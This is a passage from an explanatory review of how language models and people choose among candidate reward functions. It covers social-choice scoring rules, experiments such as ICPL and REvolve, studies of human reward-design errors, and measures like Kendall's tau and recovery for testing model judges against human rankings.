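The first step holds because the winner's measured value is at most $1/\alpha$ times its true value. The second holds because $\tilde R$ had the highest measured value. The third holds because the best candidate's measured value is at least $\alpha$ times its true value. The winner's true value is therefore at least $\alpha^2$ times the best candidate's, so the relative regret, the share of that value the choice loses, is at most $1 - \alpha^2$. For $\alpha = 0.9$, that is 19%.

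The limit can't be tightened in general. If two candidates have true scores of 100 and 81 on a single clause, and the scorer marks the first down by 10% and the second up by a ninth, both come out at 90 and the worse one may win.

The guarantee is much weaker for ratings from 1 to 5. If the model rates a candidate 3 when it deserves 2, $\alpha$ can be at most two-thirds, and the limit rises to 56%. Because $\alpha$ covers the largest error on any clause for any candidate, one such mistake among 40 ratings (20 candidates on two clauses) is enough to raise the limit this much.

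The bound also requires positive scores, which the system does not always produce. The simulator scorer reports changes from the standard reward function, so a candidate that harms a group gets a negative score on that clause. Taken literally, the Nash rule would give the same product, 0.01, to a candidate that makes both groups 10% worse off and one that makes both 10% better off. The bound also compares candidates only by the user's formula and the "true" clause scores. If either misrepresents what the staff want, the regret by their own standard could be far larger than the bound.

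### Tests on requests with two groups

The experiments simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Verma and colleagues wrote 12 requests, each favouring two groups defined by high or low age, income or education. They ran every request on 15 simulated populations based on the health programme's records and on another 15 that were fully artificial. In the first set, the mothers' characteristics and their behaviour without calls came from real data, but the researchers generated the effects of calls because real calls were too rare to give reliable estimates.

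To evaluate the results, they took "low" and "high" to mean the lowest and highest bracket of each feature. They then measured how much each favoured group's engagement changed compared with the standard reward function. For the populations based on real records, the averages over 180 runs were:

| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |
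| Decision-Language Model with guidance on how to choose | 4.3% | −5.0% |
| Simulator scores, utilitarian rule | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Simulator scores, Nash rule | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulator scores, egalitarian rule | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Model scores, utilitarian rule | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Model scores, Nash rule | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Model scores, egalitarian rule | 8.2% | −1.6% |

With simulator scores, the system did better than the Decision-Language Model under all three rules. The same was true of the artificial populations, where its sums were 28.9%, 28.3% and 16.4%, against 3.9% for the Decision-Language Model. Part of the advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from, since the formula picks from all 20 while the Decision-Language Model picks from four in each round. The researchers did not test a version in which the language model chose freely from the full pool.

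Model scores gave a much smaller improvement. According to the paper's main text, they still beat every baseline, but this is true only for the artificial populations. On the populations based on real records, the Nash rule with model scores did worse than the Decision-Language Model on both measures, and the utilitarian rule did worse for the less fortunate group. Only the egalitarian rule improved on both measures. This may be partly because the ratings are coarse. With 20 candidates and five possible ratings, at least four candidates must share a rating on each clause, and the formula cannot separate candidates with identical ratings on every clause.

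So most of the benefit came from the simulator. Without it, applying an explicit rule to a language model's ratings was not reliably better than letting the model choose.

The egalitarian results also cast doubt on the scores. This rule picks the candidate whose lowest score is highest, so it should do the most for the group that does worse. Yet the sum of the changes was about half as large as under the utilitarian rule, and the group that did worse gained 2.1%, compared with 2.2% under the utilitarian rule. That could not happen if the scores used to choose the candidate matched those in the evaluation. They differ because the simulator scorer relies on the model's idea of "low income", whereas the evaluation uses the researchers' definition.

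Verma and colleagues also tried broader definitions of "low" and "high". When each covered two brackets, the group that did worse fared better under the egalitarian rule (a 0.3% gain) than under the utilitarian one (a 1.2% loss), as one would expect. With three brackets, the simulator-based methods still did best, but the two groups' changes added up to a net loss under every method in the table, ranging from −0.4% to −10.5%. If the request meant three brackets, the programme would have done better to keep the standard reward function. Three of the five age brackets would be a very loose definition of "old", but a health worker could reasonably mean two.

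### Groups the request does not mention

Favouring one group can take calls away from others that nobody meant to affect. In one simulation, a request to prioritise mothers with low incomes reduced engagement among highly educated mothers, because income and education are related. Verma and colleagues call this an unintended shift. The staff might accept it, but if they asked only about income, they would have no reason to check education.

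In the Social Choice Language Model, a user can add a clause asking for as little change as possible in a feature the request doesn't mention. The score for that clause depends on the earth mover's distance between the distributions of engagement under the candidate reward function and the standard one. This distance measures how much engagement would have to move between brackets, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

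The researchers tested such clauses on the 12 two-group requests and on six that favoured a single group, using simulator scores and the utilitarian rule. For comparison, they asked the Decision-Language Model in words to avoid unintended shifts and showed it the standard distribution. On the populations based on real records, the results were:

| Method | Change for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
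|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model with added clauses | 15.4% | 0.099 |

The written request barely reduced the shift in benefits and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. The added clauses cut the shift by more than two-thirds. Without those clauses, the Social Choice Language Model shifted benefits about as much as the Decision-Language Model did, so an explicit rule protects other groups only if someone has made protecting them one of its aims.

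The comparison on unintended shift favours the new system somewhat, because it selects candidates by the same distance that the evaluation uses. The rise from 13.1% to 15.4% is also odd, because adding aims to a choice should not improve the result on the original ones if the scores are accurate. The rise may be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points, or the original scores may have been an imperfect guide to the researchers' measure.

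Adding a clause on total engagement showed a clearer trade-off. Without it, favouring particular groups reduced engagement across all mothers by 5.4% compared with the standard reward function. The clause cut that loss to 3.9%, but it also cut the favoured groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%. This approach leaves staff to decide questions such as how to weigh total engagement against gains for the favoured groups.

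### How far the scores can be trusted

Even when people set the rule, a language model still supplies most of what goes into the formula. In one version, it rates the candidates directly. In the other, it writes the single-clause reward functions that serve as the standard, and these can be wrong. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the request was to focus on young mothers, but the function rewards engagement among mothers who left school between the sixth and ninth grades. If a function like this became the standard for a clause about young mothers, the simulator would give a precise measure of how well each candidate served mothers with that level of schooling, rather than young mothers.

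Pan and colleagues show how much a rule's results depend on whose scores go into it. They used a dataset in which four people compared pairs of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall verdict. When the researchers applied the dominance rule to each person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied the same rule to the average of the other three people's scores for the same answers, the figure rose to 28.8%.

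A model's scores can obscure a trade-off in the same way. For 23 pairs in this collection, all four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect. Pan and colleagues told GPT-6.1-sol to name a winner only if one answer dominated, but it named one in 16 of 45 valid trials. It applied the rule correctly to its own scores every time, but in those 16 trials the scores did not show the conflict that the people saw.

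Verma and colleagues did not ask health workers to rank candidates, choose a formula or explain what they meant by "low income", so nobody knows whether the programme's staff would endorse the Social Choice Language Model's choices. The same is true of the Decision-Language Model.

Its defenders can reply that explicit scores, like the metrics that LEARN-Opt writes, at least give people something to check. The faulty function for young mothers is a single line of code, and someone who knew the feature list could spot the mistake in seconds. A user can also correct one clause alone, or try another formula on the same scores without running new simulations. If the winner is the same under all three rules, the staff don't need to argue about which rule is right. When a language model only picks a winner, a user who disagrees can't tell whether it misread the results or weighed the groups differently.

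This is a good reason to prefer explicit scores even when they are no more accurate, but only if someone looks at them. It is also a reason to have ordinary code do the final calculation. In another test, Pan and colleagues gave six smaller models a ready-made list showing which answer was better on each criterion and told them not to use majority voting. The models still named winners in 9% to 81% of the cases where the criteria conflicted, although versions that reasoned before answering almost never made this error.

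### Helping people choose the rule

Few health workers will have a view on the right value of $p$. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, note that $p$-means are the only formulas that satisfy several standard requirements together, including that the clauses count equally and that a gain for one never lowers the total value. These requirements don't settle $p$, however, and small changes in $p$ can sometimes produce very different policies.

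They propose finding a small set of policies that covers the whole range of $p$ and showing people what each policy would do for each group. In simulations based on the same health programme, a single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best possible value for every $p$, and a set of two achieved 98.2%, so the exact rule may matter little there. In a simulated disaster-relief problem with 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy guaranteed only 70.6% and four were needed to reach 99.8%, so choosing the wrong rule could lose much more value.

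People can also state a range of acceptable weights and let the system decide only when every weighting in the range gives the same winner. In the earlier example, A beats B on a weighted sum whenever the first clause has more than three-sevenths (about 43%) of the weight. A planner who accepts any weight from 50% to 70% for that clause gets A, while one who accepts any weight from 30% to 60% gets no answer and has to look at the two candidates and decide.

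Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 human comparisons of AI systems, each with scores on four criteria. Letting each criterion's weight vary between 20% and 40% settled 756 comparisons that dominance alone had left open. The results contradicted people's overall verdicts in 3.9% of these cases, compared with 0.9% of those where one system dominated. About a fifth of all the comparisons remained undecided and would go back to a person.

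## The case for keeping the choice with people

People often find out which outcome they want only by watching, so a person who is handed an undecided case may not yet know how to decide it. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up the robot should be, and the user didn't realise that this mattered until they saw it lie the wrong way. One sentence of feedback corrected the behaviour. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) connects the difficulty to Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can tell.

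Researchers have seen the same thing in people who grade text written by language models. Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) needed criteria to grade, but couldn't say what their criteria were until they had done some grading. The resulting changes are called criteria drift. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring cases by blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Users of the writing tool in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their scoring guides when they applied them to actual samples.

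If designers would add a requirement only after seeing the behaviour, the brief cannot contain it, and a selector working from the brief has to rely on its default preference. That preference may match what the designers want, as it did when RDA's model required two hands for the package, but nothing in the selector's input can confirm the match. The designers' own reaction to the results defines the intended objective, so this argument holds even if people are no better than models at judging.

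The argument applies only to people whose own objective the reward function is meant to capture. A hired rater who reads the same brief has to guess at the missing requirement, just as a model does. The argument also shows only that designers need to watch the robot's behavior, not that they need to choose the reward function themselves. A designer who has seen the robot lie the wrong way can add the missing requirement to the brief and let the model choose again.

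Some new criteria may also be reactions to whatever the samples happened to contain. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), some themes in participants' criteria became less common once they saw outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Language models also fitted their criteria to the outputs. If criteria drift partly for this reason, people who see different candidates may end up wanting something different.

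### Early systems: comments and comparisons

Text2Reward works on one reward function at a time, so its users criticise that function rather than choose among candidates. After each training run, a user watches a video of the agent and writes a comment, and the language model rewrites the code. When the model had started with an expert's reward function for another task as an example, two rounds of comments could raise the success rate on a cube-stacking task from 0% to 100%. Without the example, the first attempts were worse and the comments helped less. The researchers wrote the comments themselves and tried only six starting functions, three with the example and three without.

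REvolve has people choose. In each of seven generations, the system trains policies on 16 candidates, and ten evaluators each compare 20 pairs of video clips, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. An Elo system, the method used to rate chess players, turns the results into scores. Evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked. REvolve keeps any candidate that scores at least the average of its subgroup, because Hazra and colleagues think that Eureka discards useful material by keeping only the winner.

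New evaluators preferred the policies from the human-guided version to those from an automatic version that used a hand-written metric. This held on all three tasks, with Elo scores of 1575 against 1529 for driving, 1586 against 1514 for a running humanoid, and 1594 against 1524 for a robot hand opening a door. On the standard Elo scale, a 70-point gap means the policy with the higher score wins about 60% of comparisons.

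The human-guided version also scored higher on the hand-written metric. Better selection is unlikely to explain this, since people can hardly be better than the metric itself at picking the candidates that score highest on it. The automatic version also received statistics about the reward components instead of the evaluators' comments, so the comments may explain much of the gain. With only two runs per method, chance may explain some of it too.

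### In-Context Preference Learning

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, describe a system that asks much less of people. ICPL stands for In-Context Preference Learning, and it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task description and information about the simulator, and writes six reward functions. It replaces any that do not run.
2. The system trains a policy on each one and makes a video of the result.
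3. A person picks the best video and the worst.
4. The model receives the code behind both, along with a record of how each part of the reward behaved in training. It also receives the training records of earlier winners and a description, written by another model, of how the winning code has changed from round to round. It then writes six new reward functions.
5. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

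People can make the choice with 49 comparisons. In each of five rounds, they pick the best of six videos, which takes five comparisons, and the worst of the remaining five, which takes four. The final choice adds four more to those 45. Older methods, which train a neural network from scratch to predict people's preferences, can need more than 10,000 comparisons to learn a task as simple as pressing a button.

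### The experiment with simulated preferences

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL on nine simulated robot tasks, using the benchmark's own metric to pick the best and worst candidates. On a task where a four-legged robot runs, ICPL scored 12.04 after 49 comparisons, while the best of three older methods reached 8.54 after 15,000. On two tasks where a robot hand turns an object, ICPL scored 13.23 and 25.03, and none of the older methods reached 0.4. When the model wrote 30 reward functions without feedback, the best scored 9.35 on the running task and 9.48 and 23.88 on the hand tasks. Much of the advantage over the older methods therefore comes from the model's ability to write reward code. All these figures are the best of five runs.

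Eureka, limited to six candidates a round, did about as well as ICPL, although Eureka's model also saw the metric's numerical values. Knowing which candidates came first and last was apparently enough for the revisions. A judge who can rank outcomes but can't score them can therefore still guide a search. But every choice in this experiment came from the metric and contained no error, so the results can't show how well people choose.

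### The experiments with real people

Seven volunteers with no experience of the tasks then took the metric's place, five of them on benchmark tasks and two on a new task. Yu and colleagues left out three of the nine benchmark tasks because the model solved them at the first attempt. They left out a fourth, in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because people could not tell from a video whether it was obeying. The results on the other five were:

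| Task and metric | No feedback | Simulated choices | People's choices | People's gain over no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: distance from target, as a negative number | −0.0410 | −0.0195 | −0.0183 | 55.4% |
| Ant: forward progress | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 19.2% |
| Humanoid: forward progress | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 1.0% |
| Shadow hand: successful turns in a row | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 13.3% |
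| Allegro hand: successful turns in a row | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 1.1% |

In the paper, the average gain was 18.4% when people made the choices and 27.4% when the choices were simulated. Most of the human figure comes from the quadcopter task, where the improvement was about 0.02 and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.3. Without that task, the average gain is about 9% for people and 21% for simulated choices. The experiments also switched from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o, and the "no feedback" scores appear to come from GPT-4, so a better model may account for part of the human gain. On the other hand, the volunteers picked their own final policy, while the other two conditions used the policy that scored best on the metric.

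An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), follows one volunteer through the humanoid task. In the first round, the six policies scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94 on a metric that the volunteer could not see. The volunteer rejected the two that mostly spun on the spot and the two slower runners. The remaining two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. The search recovered from this mistake, and by the fifth round the chosen policy scored 6.98.

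The new task, making a humanoid "jump like a real human", had no metric. The most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This would pass a simple test for jumping, because the robot leaves the ground. In the first round, the volunteer passed over this behaviour and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never got off the floor. The volunteer chose it for its promise, which a score based on current performance would have missed. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

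Seventeen of 20 other volunteers preferred this jump to the best result from a search without feedback. A person had picked the final video in both cases, so the vote measures the value of human guidance during the search. No model took the volunteer's place, so the vote does not show that a model would have guided the search worse. The vote also covered only one pair of videos.

### What matched comparisons show

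A fair test would change only who ranks the candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes close. It compares six published systems on shared code, using the same learning algorithm on each benchmark and, for all but one system, eight candidates in each of five rounds. REvolve performed best overall, but in these runs it ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward, without people, so the result supports its search method and is not evidence for or against human selection. The shared code does not include ICPL, and although it includes Text2Reward and the racing system, neither was among the six compared.

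The improved RDA performed better when it ranked candidates by the benchmark's reward than by a model's rating, and this is the only comparison that isolates the ranking signal. In a separate test of 30 design choices, scoring candidates by task success was one of only four that clearly helped. The ranking signal therefore matters, but it is still unknown whether people would provide a better one than a model.

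When the researchers rated 257 video clips themselves, they found that some camera angles hid the part of the scene that determined whether the task had succeeded. The model judge had missed this problem and scored those clips anyway, whereas the human inspection led to new recordings. People can object that the evidence is inadequate, which a selector built to return a score may never do.

People judging from video are still limited by what it shows. The two raters' judgements of task completion had a rank correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 on simple table-top tasks, but only 0.36 on the care-robot tasks. Their ratings on the care-robot tasks averaged 0.45, compared with 0.24 for the benchmark, because from the camera's distance they often could not see whether the tool was touching the patient. Someone choosing a care robot from such videos would also need data on the contact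 forces.

### Time, disagreement and error

The obvious objection to keeping the choice with people is the time it takes. Comparing every pair of candidates for one Eureka task takes the 3,000 comparisons counted earlier. Picking only the best of 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons per round, or 375 over 25 rounds, which is just over six hours at a minute each. That is manageable, but a single mistaken comparison can then eliminate the best candidate, which would have other chances if every pair were compared.

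Waiting for training may be a bigger burden on people than watching the results. Each ICPL experiment with real people lasted two to three days because every round needed new training. Each generation of REvolve's driving task took about 50 hours on 16 processors, so seven generations took about two weeks, and evaluators were needed after each one. The number of comparisons also grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so a single designer could not handle a search over thousands.

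People also disagree with each other. When two raters judged the same clips in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task in the way they expected. These figures come from only 24 and 17 pairs of ratings, respectively. The case for asking people is strongest for qualities like naturalness, which designers struggle to write down, but the raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion. People can still agree about bad behaviour, as they did with the walking and crawling humanoids, which received the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings.

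Combining several people's votes, as REvolve does, can favour a compromise that none of them would have picked. Using a model instead gives a single answer but does not settle whose preference should count.

The most serious evidence against human designers comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The study asked 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning to produce the best agent they could in the grid world with food and water. Of the 30 reward functions submitted, 16 failed to encode the task when the food and water were far apart. Under one of these 16, the agent's best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

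Booth and colleagues also looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen (68%) had discarded a function that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One participant submitted a function that scored 1,031 under one of these algorithms after discarding another that scored 138,092. The researchers call this overfitting because the designers had fitted their rewards to their own training setup.

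The participants' choices may still have been good for the setup they were using. They had to submit a reward function together with an algorithm and settings of their choice, and the test for overfitting replaced those with standard ones. Problems arise when somebody reuses the reward function with a different algorithm or settings. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the resulting agents did, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

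A language model that judges trained policies faces the same problem as a person who judges them. Watching the agents identifies a good policy under one setup, so designers who change the setup later need to choose again.

The reward functions that failed to encode the task show a different weakness. Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, and few considered how rewards add up over time. This is a mistake in reasoning about code, like those made by the practitioners Muslimani and colleagues tested. Such mistakes are a good reason not to have people choose by reading reward functions, but a much weaker reason not to have them choose by watching the results.

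### Letting a model make the shortlist

A natural compromise is for a model to discard most of the candidates and a person to choose from the rest. The racing system is an extreme case, since the person sees only the top-ranked driver. It also discards candidates that are less consistent with earlier preferences before training, so nobody sees the behaviour they would produce.

Let $S$ be the shortlist and $c$ the candidate that the person picks from it. The regret then has two parts:

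$$F(\pi_{i^*}) - F(\pi_c) = \Big[F(\pi_{i^*}) - \max_{i \in S} F(\pi_i)\Big] + \Big[\max_{i \in S} F(\pi_i) - F(\pi_c)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from leaving the best policy off the shortlist, and the second is the loss from the person failing to pick the best policy on it. Watching the policies carefully can reduce only the second loss. In the humanoid example, if a model had dropped the policy that scored 5.94, the best remaining policy would have scored 4.52, and no choice from the shortlist could have made up the difference.

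How much work it takes to keep the choice with people depends on which mistakes the model makes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On policies with low scores, the model judge was about as accurate as the human raters. On policies with high scores, its average error rose to about 0.42, while the raters' stayed near 0.23. This suggests using the model to remove clear failures and letting a person choose from a fairly long list of plausible candidates.

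The robot that tried to jump with both legs clearly failed, since it never left the ground. A model might have kept it if the brief asked for a human-like jump, but a filter that checked for height would have discarded it. That loss would have mattered more than the robot's first-round performance suggests, because later rounds build on earlier winners. The 2024 version of *ICPL* notes that one-legged jumps improved little with further revision.

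A person choosing from a shortlist may not notice that anything is missing. If people discover their criteria by looking at examples, the shortlist also shapes what they come to want. Someone who sees only one-legged jumps might never think to ask for two-legged ones.

One safeguard is to show the designer a few rejected candidates at random. Suppose a model rejects 12 candidates in each round, and three of them share a quality the designer would value. Two random picks would include at least one of the three 45% of the time, and over five such rounds the chance rises to 95%. Random checks are good at revealing a quality the model keeps rejecting, but they will usually miss a single good candidate that it dropped by accident. They also help only if the system has kept the rejected reward functions, so that the designer can put one back into the search.

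## How to measure agreement with a ranking people prefer

Before letting a language model make any part of the choice, a designer can test it on candidate reward functions that people have already ranked and measure how closely its choices agree with that ranking. A model can score well on some common measures even when it picks badly.

### Collecting the comparisons

Researchers usually build the ranking from pairwise choices, because it is easier to say which of two videos is better than to put ten in order. BASALT, a competition for agents that carry out loosely defined tasks in Minecraft, uses this method. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that for each comparison, the organisers chose two agents, one task and one random seed, and showed a contractor the two videos. Because both agents had the same seed, neither had an easier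 start. The organisers needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking settled.

In the 2022 competition, judges could also call a draw. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers, after the organisers removed 417 low-quality ones. The organisers also recorded two human players and an agent that acted at random, to mark the top and bottom of the scale. A designer can likewise include a deliberately bad policy, since a judge who prefers it is probably not paying attention.

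Judges should be the designers or people who know what the designers want. They should not know which reward function produced which video, what the selector chose, or how either policy scored on a metric, because any of these could sway them. Several people should judge each pair, since a single verdict can't show whether people agree. Judges should also be allowed to call a draw. Otherwise, those who see no difference have to guess, and the selector's score drops when its choice doesn't match the guess.

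### From pairs to a ranking

The standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which the racing system of Ma and colleagues applies to a language model's choices. It gives each candidate $i$ a number $u_i$, its utility, and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

A computer finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, and sorting the options by utility gives the ranking. Only the differences between utilities matter, so analysts set the zero point by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, A's utility is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ above B's. If they also prefer B to C 70% of the time, A's utility is about 1.69 above C's, and the model predicts that judges would prefer A to C 84% of the time.

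The Bradley–Terry model can rank two candidates that nobody compared directly, but only if a chain of other comparisons links them (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). If every pair has been compared the same number of times, counting wins gives the same order.

The basic model has no room for draws. A common fix, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes, is to count a draw as half a win for each side. The Davidson model instead gives draws their own probability. In terms of the utilities, the formula that *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives for it becomes

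$$P(\text{draw}) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + e^{(u_i-u_j)/2} + e^{-(u_i-u_j)/2}}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common draws are. At $\nu = 1$, two equally good candidates draw a third of the time. Draws become rarer as the gap in quality widens.

Sometimes people's combined choices do not form a ranking. Suppose one judge ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three policies the same utility, which hides the cycle. With less symmetrical data, the model produces a ranking despite the cycle, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that such rankings may be unstable or distorted. Checking for cycles is therefore worthwhile before penalising a selector for departing from the ranking.

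### Five candidates, two selectors

Suppose people rank five candidates A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. Five candidates make ten pairs. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that the selector puts in the same order as people do, and $Q$ the number it reverses. Without ties, the agreement rate and Kendall's tau are

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{P}{P+Q}, \qquad \tau = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

Tau is therefore twice the agreement rate minus one, and the two measures carry the same information. Top-choice agreement is the share of tests in which the selector's first choice is also people's first choice. Two selectors might do as follows:

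| Selector's ranking | Pairs in people's order | Agreement rate | Kendall's tau | Picks A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.8 | No |
| A, E, D, C, B | 4 of 10 | 40% | −0.2 | Yes |

The first selector makes only one mistake, but that mistake leads it to choose the wrong reward function. The second reverses every pair that doesn't include A and still picks the right winner.

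How much the first selector's mistake matters depends on how good B is. If $v_i$ is the value people place on candidate $i$ and the selector picks $c$, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_i v_i - v_c.$$

Suppose people value the candidates at 90, 60, 55, 50 and 45. The first selector's regret is 30, and the second's is 0. Despite a tau of 0.8, the first selector does no better than a random pick, which would also be worth 60 on average. If B were worth 88 instead of 60, the first selector's ranking and tau would be the same but its regret would be only 2.

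Bradley-Terry utilities are a poor source of values for measuring regret, because they reflect how reliably people prefer one candidate to another rather than how much better it is. If every judge prefers A to B because it is very slightly smoother, the gap in utility will be huge. A designer who wants to measure regret should also ask the judges to rate each policy, or to say how much they would mind getting the one they like less.

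The second selector may also have been lucky. Picking at random from five candidates finds the best one 20% of the time, so one correct pick is weak evidence of skill. Top-choice agreement and regret are informative only when averaged over many separate pools of candidates.

A selector that only makes a shortlist needs to pass an easier test. Both selectors would include A on a shortlist of two. In a system like ICPL, which also shows the worst candidate to the model that writes the revisions, the second selector would do harm by naming B as the worst.

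### Ties

Many selectors give ratings on a coarse scale, so they produce ties. The tau-b version of Kendall's tau allows for them:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only by the selector and $Y_0$ the pairs tied only by people. Pairs that both sides tie drop out.

Suppose a selector rates A, B and C at 4 and D and E at 3. It orders six pairs correctly, reverses none and ties four, so $\tau_b = 6/\sqrt{10 \times 6} \approx 0.77$. Its agreement rate is 100% if ties are left out and 80% if each tie counts as half an agreement. But the selector has to choose at random among A, B and C, so it finds the best candidate only a third of the time. With the first set of values above, its average regret is about 22. An agreement rate means little without the number of ties and how they were counted.

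### A respectable correlation with poor choices

Researchers often check a model judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole set of examples. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested whether a judge with a decent correlation also makes good choices when picking the best of several answers to the same prompt. This task resembles picking the best of several policies trained for the same brief.

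The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a service where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with stored reference scores. To measure the quality of the choices, the study uses recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{value of judge's picks} - \text{value of random picks}}{\text{value of best picks} - \text{value of random picks}}.$$

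This is the same as one minus the selector's average regret divided by the average regret of random picks. In the five-candidate example, the first selector's recovery is 0% if B is worth 60 and 92% if B is worth 88. GPT-5's results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs to which the judge gave equal scores | 66.5% |
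| Agreement rate, leaving out ties | 67.6% |
| Agreement rate, counting unresolved ties as half | 55.2% |
| Best answer picked (chance: 25%) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The overall correlation is higher than the correlation within prompts because some prompts get good answers from every chatbot and others get bad ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. The judge's scores separated hard prompts from easy ones, but that doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

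Correlating a selector's ratings with people's ratings across several tasks can overstate how well the selector ranks policies within each task. Suppose nearly every policy succeeds at a pole-balancing task and nearly every policy falls over in a humanoid task. If the selector and people both rate the pole-balancing policies higher, the correlation over the two tasks together will be high even if the selector orders the policies within each task at random. Calculating each measure within a task and then averaging over tasks avoids this problem.

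Easy candidates also make a selector look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. An automated reward search produces many obvious failures, such as robots that never leave the floor. These failures should count for little in the test, especially because the model judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* was weakest on policies with high scores. Bad policies that a designer includes to check the judges' attention should not count at all.

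Asking the model to compare answers directly instead of scoring them may help. On 7,000 pairs, this cut GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Those recovery figures are for choosing between two answers, and they are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, so a designer needs to try both methods on pools of the size the selector will choose from.

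Four other models and the newer GPT-5.2 then judged the same sample of 500 prompts. For all five, the correlation was higher overall than within prompts. Recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, and models with a higher correlation within prompts tended to have higher recovery.

Landesberg estimates that achieving half the possible improvement requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and achieving three-quarters requires 0.76. These thresholds would differ for other collections of answers. The reference scores, which Landesberg accepted from earlier work, are also only proxies for quality. The study is therefore better evidence that the measures can disagree than of how well models match people.

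### Comparing a reward function with a person

Kendall's tau can also compare a person with a reward function. Muslimani and colleagues have a person rank a set of recorded runs, and then rank the same runs by the total reward that the function would give them:

$$G_R(h) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{t+1}.$$

Here $h$ is a run, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward after step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The trajectory alignment coefficient is the tau-b between the two rankings. This score helped practitioners choose rewards in the grid world with food and water.

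In the driving example from the same paper, the four outcomes (safe trip, occasional crash, parked, certain crash) make six pairs. The reward function gets only one pair wrong, ranking the occasional crash above the parked car, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

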